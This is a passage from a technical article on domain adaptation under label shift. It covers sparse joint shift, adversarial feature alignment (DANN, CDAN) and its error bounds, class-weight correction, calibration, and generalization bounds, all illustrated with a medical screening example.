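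He and colleagues ran into this problem with their own method, which trains one neural network for u and another for v. Without target labels, the training objective favours any pair that reproduces the target's inputs, including the covariate-shift solution v(y) = 1. To discourage that solution, they limit the number of distinct values u can take. They tested the method on 2,625 source points and 3,000 target points simulated from the wealth and health example. Its average negative log-likelihood on the target (lower is better) was 0.626, compared with 0.600 for a model trained on labelled target data and 0.765 for one trained only on source data. Methods based on covariate shift, label shift and GLS did no better than the source model. This is weak evidence for real applications, because the true u in the simulation takes just two values, one for rich people and one for poor people, which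 suits the restriction very well.

### Letting a few features shift freely

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2022), in *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift*, make a different assumption, sparse joint shift. The label and a few features may change together in any way, but the remaining features keep the same distribution given the label and those few. Their example is a model that predicts which customers will leave a company. Two years later, more customers leave in some states and fewer in others, but within each state, the other features are distributed as before among those who leave and among those who stay. This is not a factorizable joint shift, because that would change the odds of leaving by the same factor in every state.

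The example in which the scanner depends on the label is a sparse joint shift, with the scanner type as the shifted feature. Tasche (2023) derives a correction for such cases in *Sparse joint shift in multinomial classification*. It has the same form as the correction for label shift, but the weights come from the label proportions among patients with the same value of the shifted feature. On the new scanner, 90% of source patients and 10% of target patients are sick, so the weights are 1/9 for the sick and 9 for the healthy. Applying them changes the source probability of 97.3% to the correct 30.8%. On the old scanner, 10% of patients are sick in both domains, so the weights are 1 and the source probabilities don't change.

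The analyst can find these label proportions without target labels, because label shift holds among patients on the same scanner type. The sign appears in 80% of sick patients and 20% of healthy ones. It appears in 26% of target patients on each scanner type, so 10% of them must be sick. This calculation needs a feature, such as the sign, that helps predict sickness even when the scanner type is known.

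The analyst also has to know which feature shifted. Suppose the analyst assumes it was the sign, and that the new scanner still scans 90% of the sick and 10% of the healthy, whether or not they have the sign. Half of the target patients with the sign are on the new scanner, as are half of those without it, so half of each group must be sick. This account fits the target inputs perfectly but gives a sickness rate of 50% instead of 10%. Chen and colleagues give a condition that rules out such rival accounts. For any small set of features that might be assumed to have shifted, the features outside both that set and the set that actually shifted must still distinguish the classes. With only two features, S and B, no features remain to distinguish them. The condition is easier to meet when there are many features and only a few could have shifted.

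Sparse joint shift can also make covariate shift testable. In the original screening example, suppose the analyst knows that only the scanner mix and the sickness rate have changed. If the chance of sickness for each input had stayed the same, as covariate shift requires, a theorem by Tasche implies that the sign would be as common as before among patients on the same scanner. The sign's frequency has instead fallen from 50% to 26% on both types of scanner, which rules out covariate shift.

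Chen and colleagues use sparse joint shift to estimate how well an existing model will perform on new, unlabelled data. On datasets with natural shifts, their method's estimates had up to 66% less error than those from standard approaches. Tasche found inconsistencies in their estimation procedures that could make the best solution harder to find, and suggested fixes.

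## Why is matching the features of the two domains not enough?

Because the target examples have no labels, an analyst looking for a representation that satisfies GLS can compare the overall distributions p(z) and q(z), but not p(z | y) and q(z | y). In marginal alignment, the analyst therefore looks for a mapping g that makes p(z) and q(z) equal while still allowing accurate classification of the source, hoping that a classifier trained on source features will work equally well on target features.

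### How an adversarial network aligns features

*Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues, 2015) describes a widely used method of this kind, the domain-adversarial neural network (DANN). A feature extractor computes Z from the input, a label predictor computes the class from Z, and a discriminator estimates from Z whether the example came from the source or the target. The discriminator is trained without class labels, since the analyst always knows which domain an example came from.

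Training minimizes the label predictor's loss on the source and the discriminator's loss on both domains. The feature extractor has to help the label predictor and hinder the discriminator, so it minimizes the classification loss minus λ times the discriminator's loss, where λ sets the balance. A gradient reversal layer between the extractor and the discriminator makes this easy to program. It passes the features forward unchanged and flips the sign of the gradient on the way back, so the same training step improves the discriminator and makes the two domains' features harder for it to tell apart. If the best possible discriminator does no better than chance, Z has the same distribution in both domains.

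DANN is based on a theorem that Ben-David and colleagues proved in 2006. Apart from terms for limited sample size, the theorem bounds the target error by the sum of three quantities: the source error, a distance between the two feature distributions, and the lowest total error that any single classifier could achieve on both domains. DANN reduces the first two. The third depends on the target's labels and can grow as the representation changes. Ganin and colleagues note that the target error can be low only if this third term is low, but nothing in the training objective keeps it low.

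In the screening example, the analyst wants the representation S, the sign on the scan, but 50% of source patients have the sign and only 26% of target patients do. Given equal numbers of patients from each domain, a discriminator that predicts "source" when the sign is present and "target" otherwise is right 62% of the time. Training therefore penalizes S, even though the sign is rarer in the target domain only because fewer patients there are sick.

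### The obstacle in its simplest form

Suppose alignment succeeds completely, so Z has the same distribution in both domains. The classifier computes its predictions from Z, so they also have the same distribution in both. Half of the source patients are sick, but only a tenth of the target patients are. If the classifier labels a share r of patients as sick in each domain, its error rate is at least |r − 0.5| on the source and at least |r − 0.1| on the target. Whatever r is, the two error rates add up to at least 0.4.

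The general proof uses total variation distance, written TV below. Let Ŷ be the predicted label. For any set of labels, the probabilities that Y and Ŷ fall in the set can differ only because of cases in which Y and Ŷ differ. The distance between the true and predicted label distributions is therefore at most the error rate. By the triangle inequality, going from the source's labels to the target's labels by way of the two sets of predictions cannot be shorter than going directly:

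TV(p_Y, q_Y) ≤ TV(p_Y, p_Ŷ) + TV(p_Ŷ, q_Ŷ) + TV(q_Ŷ, q_Y)

The first and last terms on the right are at most the source error and the target error. The middle term is zero when the predictions have the same distribution, which leaves

source error + target error ≥ TV(p_Y, q_Y)

In the screening example the right-hand side is 0.4. If alignment is incomplete, the middle term is at most TV(p_Z, q_Z), because computing a prediction from Z cannot make two distributions easier to tell apart. The total error is then at least TV(p_Y, q_Y) − TV(p_Z, q_Z).

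This is a bound on the sum of the errors, so the target error can still be small if the source error is large. For example, a classifier that labels everyone healthy has aligned predictions, a source error of 50% and a target error of only 10%. The bound by itself also does not prove that alignment does harm in this example, because the rule that follows the sign is not aligned and its errors of 20% in each domain also add up to 40%. The bound matters most when the labels contain little noise, since a classifier could then be almost perfect in both domains if it did not have to be aligned.

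### The Jensen-Shannon version

Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, proved a similar bound for two classes, using the Jensen-Shannon divergence D. With D measured in base-2 logarithms, it is

source error + target error ≥ ½ × (√D(p_Y, q_Y) − √D(p_Z, q_Z))²

provided that the label distributions are at least as far apart as the feature distributions. The proof follows the same route, but through square roots, because √D obeys the triangle inequality and D does not. The distance √D between true and predicted labels is at most the square root of the error rate. Squaring the resulting inequality to get back to error rates produces the factor of ½.

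The square roots are easy to lose when comparing papers. Zhao and colleagues write d_JS for the Jensen-Shannon distance, which includes the root. Tachet des Combes and colleagues use the divergence and show the roots explicitly. Luo and Ren restate the 2019 theorem with the symbol d_JS but define it as the divergence, which drops the roots. For the label proportions in the screening example, D is about 0.147. With aligned features, the correct formula gives a minimum total error of 7.3%, while the version without roots gives a minimum of only 1.1%.

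Both numbers are far below the 40% from total variation. This is always true with perfect alignment, because D is never larger than the total variation distance and the theorem then halves it. The Jensen-Shannon version also has the advantage of matching what DANN does. With natural logarithms, the lowest loss a discriminator can reach is log 4 − 2D(p_Z, q_Z), so training the features to raise that loss reduces the divergence in the bound.

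Zhao and colleagues also show that giving the source and the target separate mappings doesn't help, since the proof only needs one classifier to turn both sets of features into predictions. Their claim that, under a large label shift, reducing the feature distance and the source error "will only increase the target error" is slightly stronger than what the theorem proves. Better alignment raises the lower limit on the total error, but the actual error may be well above that limit and could still fall for a while. In their experiments with digits, the target accuracy of DANN rose quickly at first and then slowly declined.

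The bound also misses some failures. In an example from the same paper, source points are spread evenly between −1 and 0, with label 0 in the left half and label 1 in the right half. Target points are spread evenly between 1 and 2, with label 1 in the left half and label 0 in the right half. A classifier that assigns label 1 between −0.5 and 1.5 and label 0 elsewhere is perfect on both domains. Shifting the source right by 1 and the target left by 1 matches the features exactly, but every point between 0 and 1 then has opposite labels in the two domains, so any classifier's source and target errors add up to 100%. The lower bound is still zero because the label proportions are equal. Matching the features can therefore align different classes even without label shift.

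### Where the surplus goes

Label shift makes some of this mismatching unavoidable. In *Domain Adaptation with Asymmetrically-Relaxed Distribution Alignment*, Wu, Kaushik and colleagues (2019) consider a source with 50% cats and 50% dogs and a target with 75% cats and 25% dogs. If the classifier makes no mistakes on the source, half of the source features lie in a cat region and half in a dog region. Exact alignment requires the same split in the target, so a third of the target's cats must fall in the dog region, and target accuracy can be at most 75%.

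In the screening example, the surplus consists of healthy patients. Suppose each scan also contains meaningless detail, such as noise, that lets a network classify patients with the same sign and scanner type differently. The rule that follows the sign classifies 50% of the source and 26% of the target as sick. To make these percentages equal, the network has to classify more target patients as sick while adding far fewer source patients. It can do this with patients who have no sign on the new scanner, because they make up 51.8% of the target but only 10% of the source. Classifying about 57% of them as sick brings the share of positive predictions to 55.7% in both domains.

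No other aligned prediction rule has a lower source error. That error rises only from 20% to 23.4%, while the target error rises from 20% to 48.1%. An analyst watching the source accuracy and the discriminator would see a small drop in accuracy and perfectly matched features. The network matches the features by using the scanner type, which carries no information about sickness, to offset the fall in disease prevalence.

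Tachet des Combes and colleagues observed the same pattern in handwritten digits. They removed most of the 0s to 4s from the source, so that these digits made up a larger share of the target, and trained DANN. It classified 16% of the target's 1s as 8s, 26% of its 3s as 5s and 18% of its 4s as 9s. A network without any adaptation classified only 2% of the 1s as 8s and 0.4% of the 4s as 9s, but it already classified 20% of the 3s as 5s, so alignment doesn't account for all of DANN's errors.

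### Showing the discriminator the predictions

A natural response is to make the discriminator compare the domains class by class. In *Conditional Adversarial Domain Adaptation*, Long, Cao and colleagues (2017) argue that features usually form several clusters, and that a discriminator that sees only the features may fail to tell the domains apart even when their clusters do not correspond. Their conditional domain adversarial network (CDAN) also gives the discriminator the predicted class probabilities, by multiplying every feature by every probability. The result is a table with one row per class. If the prediction is certain, the predicted class's row contains the features and all other rows are zero.

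Long and colleagues explain the advantage by saying that the average of this table contains the average features of each class. Each class average is actually multiplied by the proportion of examples in that class, which their formula leaves out. This omission is harmless when the proportions are equal in both domains. Under label shift, the average tables differ even if each class has the same features in both domains, and the discriminator can use that difference to tell the domains apart.

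The 2020 theorem by Tachet des Combes and colleagues confirms that CDAN has the same problem. It extends the Jensen-Shannon bound to any number of classes and to any discriminator input from which the prediction can be recovered. The table is such an input because the filled row identifies the predicted class. If the tables have the same distribution in both domains, so do the predictions. Under label shift, the classifier must then make mistakes in at least one domain.

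*Robust Domain Adaptation* (2020) adds that the two methods have the same objective when the discriminator has unlimited capacity. The prediction is a function of Z, so such a discriminator could calculate it from Z without being given it. Real discriminators have limited capacity, so CDAN may do better in practice. Both methods are still in use, for example in *Device Invariance using Domain Adaptation on Acoustic Scene Classification* (2026), which adapts sound classifiers to recordings from different devices.

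### Two kinds of alignment that exclude each other

Conditional alignment, which GLS requires, gives Z the same distribution within each class in both domains. By Proposition 1 of Luo and Ren, marginal alignment cannot also hold when the label proportions differ and the class distributions p(z | y) are linearly independent, meaning that a weighted sum of them is zero everywhere only if all the weights are zero.

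The proof takes one line. Under conditional alignment, both domains mix the same class distributions in different proportions, so

q(z) − p(z) = Σ (q(y) − p(y)) p(z | y)

where the sum runs over the labels. Label shift means that at least some of the weights q(y) − p(y) are not zero. By linear independence the sum then cannot be zero everywhere, so Z does not have the same overall distribution in the two domains.

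For the sign S, the formula gives −0.4 × 80% + 0.4 × 20% = −24 percentage points, which is the fall from 50% to 26%. With two classes, the distance between the domains' feature distributions is always the shift in the label proportions times the distance between the classes. A representation that separates the sick from the healthy more clearly therefore increases the distance between the domains and gets a worse score from the discriminator. If it separated them perfectly, the distance would reach its maximum of 0.4.

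Linear independence can fail even for a useful Z. The earlier feature, which is always 0 in class A, always 1 in class B, and either with equal chance in class C, is an example. If the proportions of A, B and C go from 30%, 30% and 40% to 40%, 40% and 20%, the feature equals 1 half the time in both domains. Both kinds of alignment hold, and the feature still separates A from B. Luo and Ren defend requiring linear independence by saying that the class distributions should not totally overlap, but linear independence is a somewhat stronger condition, since it fails here even though no two classes have the same distribution. Still, both kinds of alignment hold in this example only because the label proportions shift in exactly the right direction, which an analyst can't count on.

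### Why no mapping can equalize the joint distributions

Under label shift, no mapping g makes the joint distribution of Z and Y the same in both domains, even if g achieves conditional alignment (Luo and Ren, Proposition 2). Adding up a joint distribution over all values of z gives the label proportions, so equal joint distributions would require equal label proportions. These proportions differ by assumption, and g can't change them because it acts only on X.

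The result gives a reason to correct the label proportions separately, since changing the features cannot correct them. But it does not by itself show that predictions suffer. When the input determines the label, the representation h\*(X) classifies both domains perfectly even though their joint distributions differ. Luo and Ren's conclusion from the result, that any mapping is "error-prone" under label shift, is therefore too strong. Their own Proposition 3 allows for this case, in which the classes are separable.

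Even when the classes overlap, the joint distributions can differ without raising the target error. The rule that follows the sign is wrong 20% of the time in both domains, and the rule that calls everyone healthy makes fewer errors in the target than in the source. But even if a classifier's error doesn't rise, a classifier trained on the source may not be the best one for the target. That depends on how the change in label proportions affects the most probable label.

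### Relaxing the match

Wu and colleagues respond to the obstacle by asking for less. (They are not the group behind the term "conditionally invariant components".) Instead of requiring p(z) and q(z) to be equal, they require

q(z) / p(z) ≤ 1 + β for every z

where β is a number that the analyst chooses. Setting β = 0 restores exact alignment. A larger β lets the target put more weight on some features than the source does, as long as it stays within the range of features that the source covers. The limit applies in one direction only, so the source may contain features that are rare or absent in the target.

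In the cat and dog example, if β is at least 0.5, the cat region can hold 50% of the source and 75% of the target, so no cat has to move. More generally, any representation that satisfies GLS meets the condition when 1 + β is at least the largest class weight. This is because, under GLS, q(z) / p(z) is the average of the class weights w(y), weighted by the source's label probabilities p(y | z), and an average cannot exceed the largest value. In the screening example, the class weights are 0.2 and 1.8, so β = 0.8 is enough for any such representation. S needs only β = 0.48, because the share of patients without the sign rises from 50% in the source to 74% in the target.

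One way to implement this is to sort the source examples in each batch by how much they resemble the target, then have the discriminator compare only the top fraction 1 / (1 + β) with the target examples. In a simulation where one class grew from 50% to 90%, several versions of the relaxed method adapted successfully, but DANN failed.

Wu and colleagues note that the right β depends on the target's label proportions, which the analyst doesn't know. If β is too small, the old obstacle remains. If it is too large, the guarantee weakens, because any source error can count up to 1 + β times in the target. They also note that training may leave some target examples outside the range of the source features, where the ratio has no upper limit.

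The most serious problem is that the condition also permits bad mappings. With β = 0.5, a network could send every target cat to the dog region and every target dog to the cat region. The density ratios would be 1.5 and 0.5, which the condition allows, but every target prediction would be wrong. Exact alignment would rule out this complete swap because the proportions would not match.

To rule out such swaps, the paper adds assumptions about the data and the mapping. Each class in the target must consist of connected clusters, and each cluster must overlap with source examples of the same class. The mapping must be continuous and must keep the source classes a minimum distance apart. A cluster then cannot be split between the two regions, and its overlap with the source places it in the correct one. These assumptions are plausible if the source contains small and medium-sized cats and dogs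 and the target contains medium-sized and large ones. They do not hold for domains without any overlap, such as computer-generated images and photographs, for which adversarial methods are especially attractive.

Relaxed alignment also doesn't correct the class proportions that the classifier learned from the source. In the screening example, it would permit S, but the predicted probabilities of sickness would still reflect the source proportions and would need correcting with class weights. The weights can also be used in the alignment itself, by matching the target features to those of the reweighted source.

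## What is the best classifier after label proportions change?

If a representation Z satisfies GLS, an analyst who knows the class weights can turn the source's probabilities into the target's with Bayes' rule.

### Correcting the probabilities

Because q(z | y) and p(z | y) are equal under GLS, Bayes' rule gives, as before,

q(y | z) = w(y) p(y | z) × p(z) / q(z)

The factor p(z) / q(z) is the same for every label, so rescaling the probabilities to sum to 1 removes it:

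q(y | z) = w(y) p(y | z) / Σ w(y′) p(y′ | z)

where the sum runs over all labels y′. The target's Bayes classifier therefore picks the label with the largest product w(y) p(y | z). The version of this formula for the full input X also required Z to be sufficient in both domains. For Z itself, GLS is enough.

The formula is about two decades older than GLS. Elkan (2001) proved it for two classes in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*. The proof concerns true probabilities, so it holds however a classifier estimates them. In 2002, Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker derived the formula for any number of classes in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, and called it "well-known". They had case-control studies in mind, where researchers recruit equal numbers of people with and without a disease. A model trained on such a sample overstates the risk in a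 population where the disease is rare. Both papers assume ordinary label shift, in which the distribution of inputs within each class stays the same.

When the label is a number, such as blood pressure, a general formula by Tasche gives the target's expected label given z as the source's average label given z, with each source case weighted by w(y).

With two classes, the correction is easiest to do in odds. Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025) use this form for clinical predictions in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*. The analyst divides a patient's odds of sickness by the overall odds in the source and multiplies by the overall odds in the target. This is why every patient's odds fall to a ninth of their original value in the screening example.

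### What the correction does to the errors

In the screening example, the correction lowers the chance of sickness from 80% to 31% for patients with the sign and from 20% to 2.7% for the rest, so the corrected classifier labels everyone healthy. Its error rate on the target is 10%, because 10% of target patients are sick and it misses all of them. The uncorrected classifier, which labels patients sick if they have the sign and healthy otherwise, has an error rate of 20%.

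When a feature has more than two values, the correction can move the cut-off for classifying a patient as sick. Suppose Z is a measurement that is normally distributed with variance 1 in each class, with a mean of −1 for healthy patients and +1 for sick patients. Half of the source patients are sick, and 10% of the target patients are. A measurement z is e^(2z) times as likely in a sick patient as in a healthy one, so the source odds of sickness are e^(2z) and the best cut-off is 0. The target odds are e^(2z) / 9, which reach 1:1 at the new cut-off, z = ½ ln 9, or about 1.10.

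| Rule | Sick patients missed | Healthy patients labelled sick | Error in the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-off at 0 | 15.9% | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| Cut-off at 1.10 | 53.9% | 1.8% | 7.0% |
| Everyone labelled healthy | 100% | 0% | 10% |

The corrected cut-off has less than half the error of the old one, and less error than labelling everyone healthy. It achieves this by missing more than half of the sick patients. Healthy patients outnumber sick ones nine to one, so false alarms dominate the error count.

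Few clinics would want that trade. "Best" here means fewest errors, with a missed disease counting the same as a false alarm. Elkan shows how to choose when the two errors have different costs. If correct decisions cost nothing, the clinic should treat a patient as sick when the probability of sickness exceeds the cost of a false alarm divided by the sum of the two costs. If missing a sick patient is nine times as bad as a false alarm, that threshold is 10%. Patients with the sign are above it and those without are below it, so the clinic should follow the sign in the target after all. In the continuous example, the same costs move the cut-off back to 0. The corrected probabilities are useful under any costs, unlike the corrected labels, which suit only one choice of costs.

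### Weighting the loss or adjusting the outputs

An analyst can apply the class weights during training or afterwards. During training, each source example's loss counts w(y) times:

(1/n) Σ w(yᵢ) ℓ(f(zᵢ), yᵢ)

Here f is the classifier, ℓ is the loss and n is the number of source examples. On average, class y contributes p(y) w(y) = q(y) times its typical loss, the same as in the target. In the screening example, 100 source patients include 40 sick and 10 healthy people with the sign. After weighting, they count as 8 and 18, so the sick make up 8 / 26 of that group, which is again 31%.

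The alternative is to train on the source data as it is and apply the correction formula to the model's probabilities. For a logistic regression on the continuous feature, this only changes the intercept, so the log-odds go from 2z to 2z − 2.20.

With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, both methods give the same classifier. If the model is too simple to represent p(y | z), weighting has an advantage because it selects the version of the model with the lowest loss on the target. Adjusting the model that best fits the source doesn't guarantee the lowest target loss.

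When a large neural network fits every training label perfectly, class weights barely affect where training ends, because there is almost no loss left to weight. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, trained a small network on four handwritten digits, two with 100 examples each and two with only 10. Without weights, the network could tell the two common digits apart by step 40, but the two rare ones only at step 183. With weights inversely proportional to each digit's frequency, it made balanced progress on all four by step 70. In their simplified mathematical model, training ends in the same place with or without weights, and the weights only change the order in which the model learns the classes. How much the weights correct a large network may therefore depend on when the analyst stops training.

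Retraining only the last layer of a large network lies between these extremes. In *Thumb on the Scale*, Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025) analyse it with a many-dimensional version of the two normal distributions above. They seek the weight that gives both classes the same error rate and so, under their assumptions, minimizes the worst-class error. With ample data, this is the ratio of the class proportions, so a class that makes up 20% of the source needs a weight of 4 relative to the other class. With only five training examples per feature, their formula for squared loss gives 7. With fewer than 2.5, no weight equalizes the errors. In their tests on photographs, smaller retraining sets also needed larger weights. The true class weights are therefore right for the loss only when data are plentiful relative to the size of the model.

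Elkan recommended training on the data as given and adjusting at the decision stage, arguing that rebalancing has little effect on standard Bayesian and decision-tree learners. Adjusting the outputs is also easy to repeat, so a hospital can keep one model and change the weights as a disease spreads or recedes. But the formula needs p(y | z), and a model's outputs may be poor estimates of it.

### Why adjusted outputs must be calibrated

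A classifier is calibrated if its probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, 80% of the patients it gives an 80% chance of being sick should be sick. Zhang, Batista and Kanhere (2026) note in *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* that most classifiers, including deep networks, are not calibrated and that many are overconfident.

Source accuracy does not reveal the problem. Suppose a network gives patients with the sign a 95% chance of sickness, when the true figure in the source is 80%. Its decisions on the source are still the best possible. But even with the correct weights, the formula only lowers 95% to 68%, so the network still labels these patients sick and misclassifies 20% of the target.

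Miscalibration can also make the correction harmful. Suppose that 70% of target patients are sick, so the weights are 1.4 for the sick and 0.6 for the healthy. The best rule is still to label patients sick only if they have the sign, which gives an error of 20%. Now suppose a network gives patients without the sign a 40% chance of being sick, when the true chance in the source population is 20%. Before the correction, the network still follows the best rule. The correction raises the 40% to 61%, so the network labels everyone sick and is wrong about 30% of patients.

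Early experiments by Saerens and colleagues show how much imperfect probabilities can worsen classification. The researchers trained neural networks on 50 cases of each class from three medical datasets and tested them on data in which one class made up 80%.

| Dataset | Accuracy without adjustment | Accuracy after adjustment with the true proportions |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 67.4% | 78.3% |
| Breast cancer | 91.3% | 92.6% |
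| Liver disorders | 68.0% | 79.1% |

Saerens and colleagues stress that adjustment always helped, and the gains for diabetes and liver disorders are large. But on both datasets the adjusted networks were less accurate than always predicting the more common class, which would have been right 80% of the time. The true Bayes classifier can never do worse than that rule. The adjustment used the correct proportions, so the shortfall must come from errors in the networks' probabilities, which are unsurprising after training on 100 cases.

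The usual remedy is to recalibrate the model on source examples held back from training. Temperature scaling does this by dividing all of a network's log-odds by one number. If the network in the continuous example gave log-odds of 4z instead of 2z, correcting for the new label proportions would put the cut-off at 0.55 and the target error at 8.7%. Dividing the log-odds by 2 first would restore the cut-off of 1.10 and the error of 7.0%.

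Calibrating with a single number cannot correct a model that systematically favours some classes, so Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation*, added a constant for each class. They tested this on retinal photographs graded for diabetic eye disease, where 73% of the source images were healthy. When they lowered the healthy share to 50%, adjusting the predictions for the new proportions raised accuracy by 2.2 percentage points without calibration and by 4.6 points with their method. When they raised it to 90%, the gains were 1.6 and 3.7 points. Part of the difference comes from better estimates of the new proportions, which they computed from the same probabilities.

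If a model is calibrated on the source and its score depends only on Z, the score can be corrected to be calibrated on the target. Such a score also satisfies GLS, so the correction formula applies to it in place of Z. For example, if 80% of the source patients with a given score are sick, then 31% of the target patients with that score are sick. With more than two classes, the whole set of class probabilities must be calibrated together. The argument fails if the score also depends on something outside Z whose distribution within a class has changed, such as the scanner type.

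Flores and colleagues point out that choosing between two labels requires calibrated probabilities only around the decision threshold. In the screening example, a corrected probability of 50% corresponds to a source probability of 90%, so the source probabilities need to be calibrated near 90%. An analyst who checked calibration only near 50%, where the source decisions are made, could miss errors that affect the corrected decisions. For several classes, Zhang and colleagues define a similarly weak condition, which requires only that the top label after the adjustment be right.

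Another solution is to keep the model's ranking of patients and choose a new cut-off. Elkan suggests this for naive Bayes classifiers, which often rank examples correctly but tend to give probabilities far too close to 0 or 1. Under GLS, we can choose the cut-off using held-out source patients, each weighted by the weight of their class. In the continuous example, with enough patients, this gives a cut-off of z = 1.10 whether the network's log-odds are 2z or 4z.

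### The Bayes classifiers of the reweighted source and the target

Luo and Ren use the reweighted source to argue that a classifier trained with GLS correction can come close to the best one for the target. The reasoning starts with its joint distribution, which under conditional alignment and with the true weights is

w(y) p(y) p(z | y) = q(y) q(z | y) = q(z, y)

The reweighted source and the target are therefore the same distribution of Z and Y, and they have the same Bayes classifier and the same Bayes error, the lowest error that any classifier using Z can reach. This is the main case of Luo and Ren's Proposition 4. In the screening example with Z = S, the Bayes classifier of the original source follows the sign, while those of the reweighted source and the target both label everyone healthy. (Their definition of the Bayes classifier assumes that the components of Z are independent within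 each class, but the argument doesn't need this.)

Proposition 4 also covers imperfect weights and imperfect alignment. It says that the two Bayes errors differ by at most

2M × TV(reweighted source, target)

where M is the largest possible loss, which is 1 when counting errors, and the distance is between the joint distributions of Z and Y. The limit can be very loose. Without any reweighting, the distance in the screening example is 0.4, so the limit is 80 percentage points, but the Bayes errors are 20% and 10%.

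The best classifiers for the source and target can also differ when their Bayes errors are similar. If 10% of patients were sick in the source and 90% in the target, it would be best to label everyone healthy in the source and everyone sick in the target. Both Bayes errors would be 10%, but the source's classifier would have an error of 90% in the target. In the main case, the classifiers agree because the distributions are equal, which is a stronger condition than having equal errors.

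Real learning methods choose from a limited set of classifiers, which may not include the Bayes classifier. Remark 3 covers the classifier from this set with the lowest error on the reweighted source. Its excess risk is that error minus the Bayes error on the reweighted source. The gap between the classifier's error on the reweighted source and the target's Bayes error is at most this excess risk plus the same distance term as before. With true weights and conditional alignment, the distance is zero and the bound is just the excess risk. The classifier then has the same error on the target as on the reweighted source, so the excess risk equals its target error minus that of the best target classifier that uses Z.

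The excess risk can still be large. In the continuous example, a linear classifier without an intercept can only cut at 0. Even perfect weights cannot move this cut-off, so its target error stays at 15.9%, 8.9 points above the best possible. Remark 3 also assumes the best classifier in the set is known. A learner with a finite sample has to find it, and errors in doing so add to the excess risk.

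### Best for which representation?

"Close to optimal" in Remark 3 means close to the best classifier that sees only Z, which can be a weak standard. For example, a constant representation satisfies GLS, and with the true weights its Bayes classifier predicts the most common target class for every input. This classifier has zero excess risk, so it is optimal in the sense of Remark 3, but it would be wrong 90% of the time if the target had ten equally common classes.

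Comparing the classifier with the best one that uses the full input adds a second term:

shortfall in the target = excess risk on the reweighted source + (Bayes error using Z − Bayes error using X)

where both Bayes errors are for the target. The bracket measures what the representation threw away, and it is zero if Z is sufficient in the target. GLS and correct weights do nothing to reduce it.

The loss may not be visible in the source. In the continuous example, suppose a network keeps only whether the measurement is above or below 0. This is a function of Z, so it satisfies GLS, and it allows the same source error as the full measurement, 15.9%. But in the target, only 37% of patients above 0 are sick, so the best classifier using this representation labels everyone healthy and has an error of 10%. The full measurement would have allowed 7.0%, because it keeps the detail needed for the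 new cut-off.

Luo and Ren's training objective offers some protection because it trains the representation and the classifier together to reduce the loss on the reweighted source. On that source, the full measurement has an error of 7.0%, compared with 10% for the above-or-below version. The logarithmic loss commonly used to train neural networks is also lower for S than for a constant in the screening example, although both have an error of 10%. With the best probabilities for each, the loss averages 0.36 bits per patient for S and 0.47 bits for the constant.

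## In what sense is the correction proved sufficient and necessary?

Luo and Ren claim that GLS correction is sufficient and necessary for transferring a classifier to the target. They base this claim on generalization bounds, inequalities that relate a classifier's target error to quantities such as its source error and the distance between the domains. An upper bound can show that a correction is sufficient, because the target error must be small whenever the bound is. Proving that the correction is necessary requires showing that something must go wrong without it.

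### How far apart the two errors can be

Let e_P(y) be the share of class y that a classifier gets wrong in the source, and e_Q(y) the same share in the target. The overall error in each domain is the average of these class errors, weighted by the label proportions. Subtracting one from the other gives

target error − source error = Σ (q(y) − p(y)) e_P(y) + Σ q(y) (e_Q(y) − e_P(y))

The first sum comes from the change in label proportions and the second from the change in class errors. Under GLS, a classifier that uses only Z has the same class errors in both domains, so the second sum is zero.

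Theorem 3.1 of Tachet des Combes and colleagues limits both parts. For k classes,

|source error − target error| ≤ L × worst-class error + 2(k − 1) × conditional error gap

Here L is the sum of the absolute differences in label proportions, and the worst-class error is the largest e_P(y). The conditional error gap is the largest change between source and target in the probability of mistaking one particular class for another.

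L is a fixed feature of the problem, the analyst can measure the worst-class error on labelled source data, and conditional alignment brings the conditional error gap to zero. Tachet des Combes and colleagues contrast their bound with older ones that involve the best labelling rule for each domain's features, which nobody knows in practice. Nobody knows the conditional error gap without target labels either, but the theorem shows that conditional alignment would reduce it.

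In the screening example, L is 0.8 and the rule that follows the sign has a worst-class error of 20%, so the theorem allows the errors to differ by up to 16 percentage points, although they are equal. The theorem is looser still for the aligned rule described earlier, which uses the scanner type to equalize the share of positive predictions. Its errors differ by about 25 points, and the theorem allows up to 69.

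Much of the slack comes from the constants. The differences q(y) − p(y) add up to zero, so the first sum is at most L/2 times the difference between the largest and smallest class errors. Each class error can change by at most k − 1 times the conditional error gap, so the factor of 2 is also unnecessary. Tightening both constants lowers the limit to 28 points for the aligned rule and to zero for the rule that follows the sign.

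The factor k − 1 remains and matters when there are many classes. For Office-Home, a set of pictures of everyday objects in 65 classes, the published multiplier is 128. A conditional error gap of 0.8 percentage points is then enough to make the theorem uninformative.

### A limit on the total error

When GLS holds exactly, Theorem 3.2 gives a simpler result for any classifier that uses only Z:

source error + target error ≤ 2 × worst-class error

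Each domain's error is an average of the same class errors, and an average cannot exceed the largest value. The target error is therefore at most the worst-class error, whatever the target's label proportions are.

In the screening example, the limit on the summed source and target errors is 0.4 for the rule that follows the sign, and its 20% error in each domain adds up to exactly that. Labelling everyone healthy would halve the target error to 10%, but the theorem guarantees nothing about that rule because its worst-class error is 100%.

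The earlier example with a normally distributed measurement has the same problem:

| Cut-off | Worst-class error | Limit on total error | Actual total error | Target error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.9% | 31.7% | 31.7% | 15.9% |
| 1.10 | 53.9% | 107.8% | 34.9% | 7.0% |

An analyst who chose the cut-off with the lower limit would pick 0 and make more than twice as many target errors as necessary. The class weights do not appear in the theorem. A low worst-class error protects a clinic that does not know how common the disease will be, whereas class weights adapt the classifier to one mix of patients.

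The algorithms of Tachet des Combes and colleagues follow this theorem. They weight the classification loss by the inverse of each class's source frequency, so that every class counts equally, and use the class weights w(y) only to align the features. In the screening example the source classes are already balanced, so weighting the loss this way changes nothing and the classifier would still follow the sign.

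### What low error implies about the features

Theorem 3.4 goes the other way, from low error to conditional alignment. For every class y,

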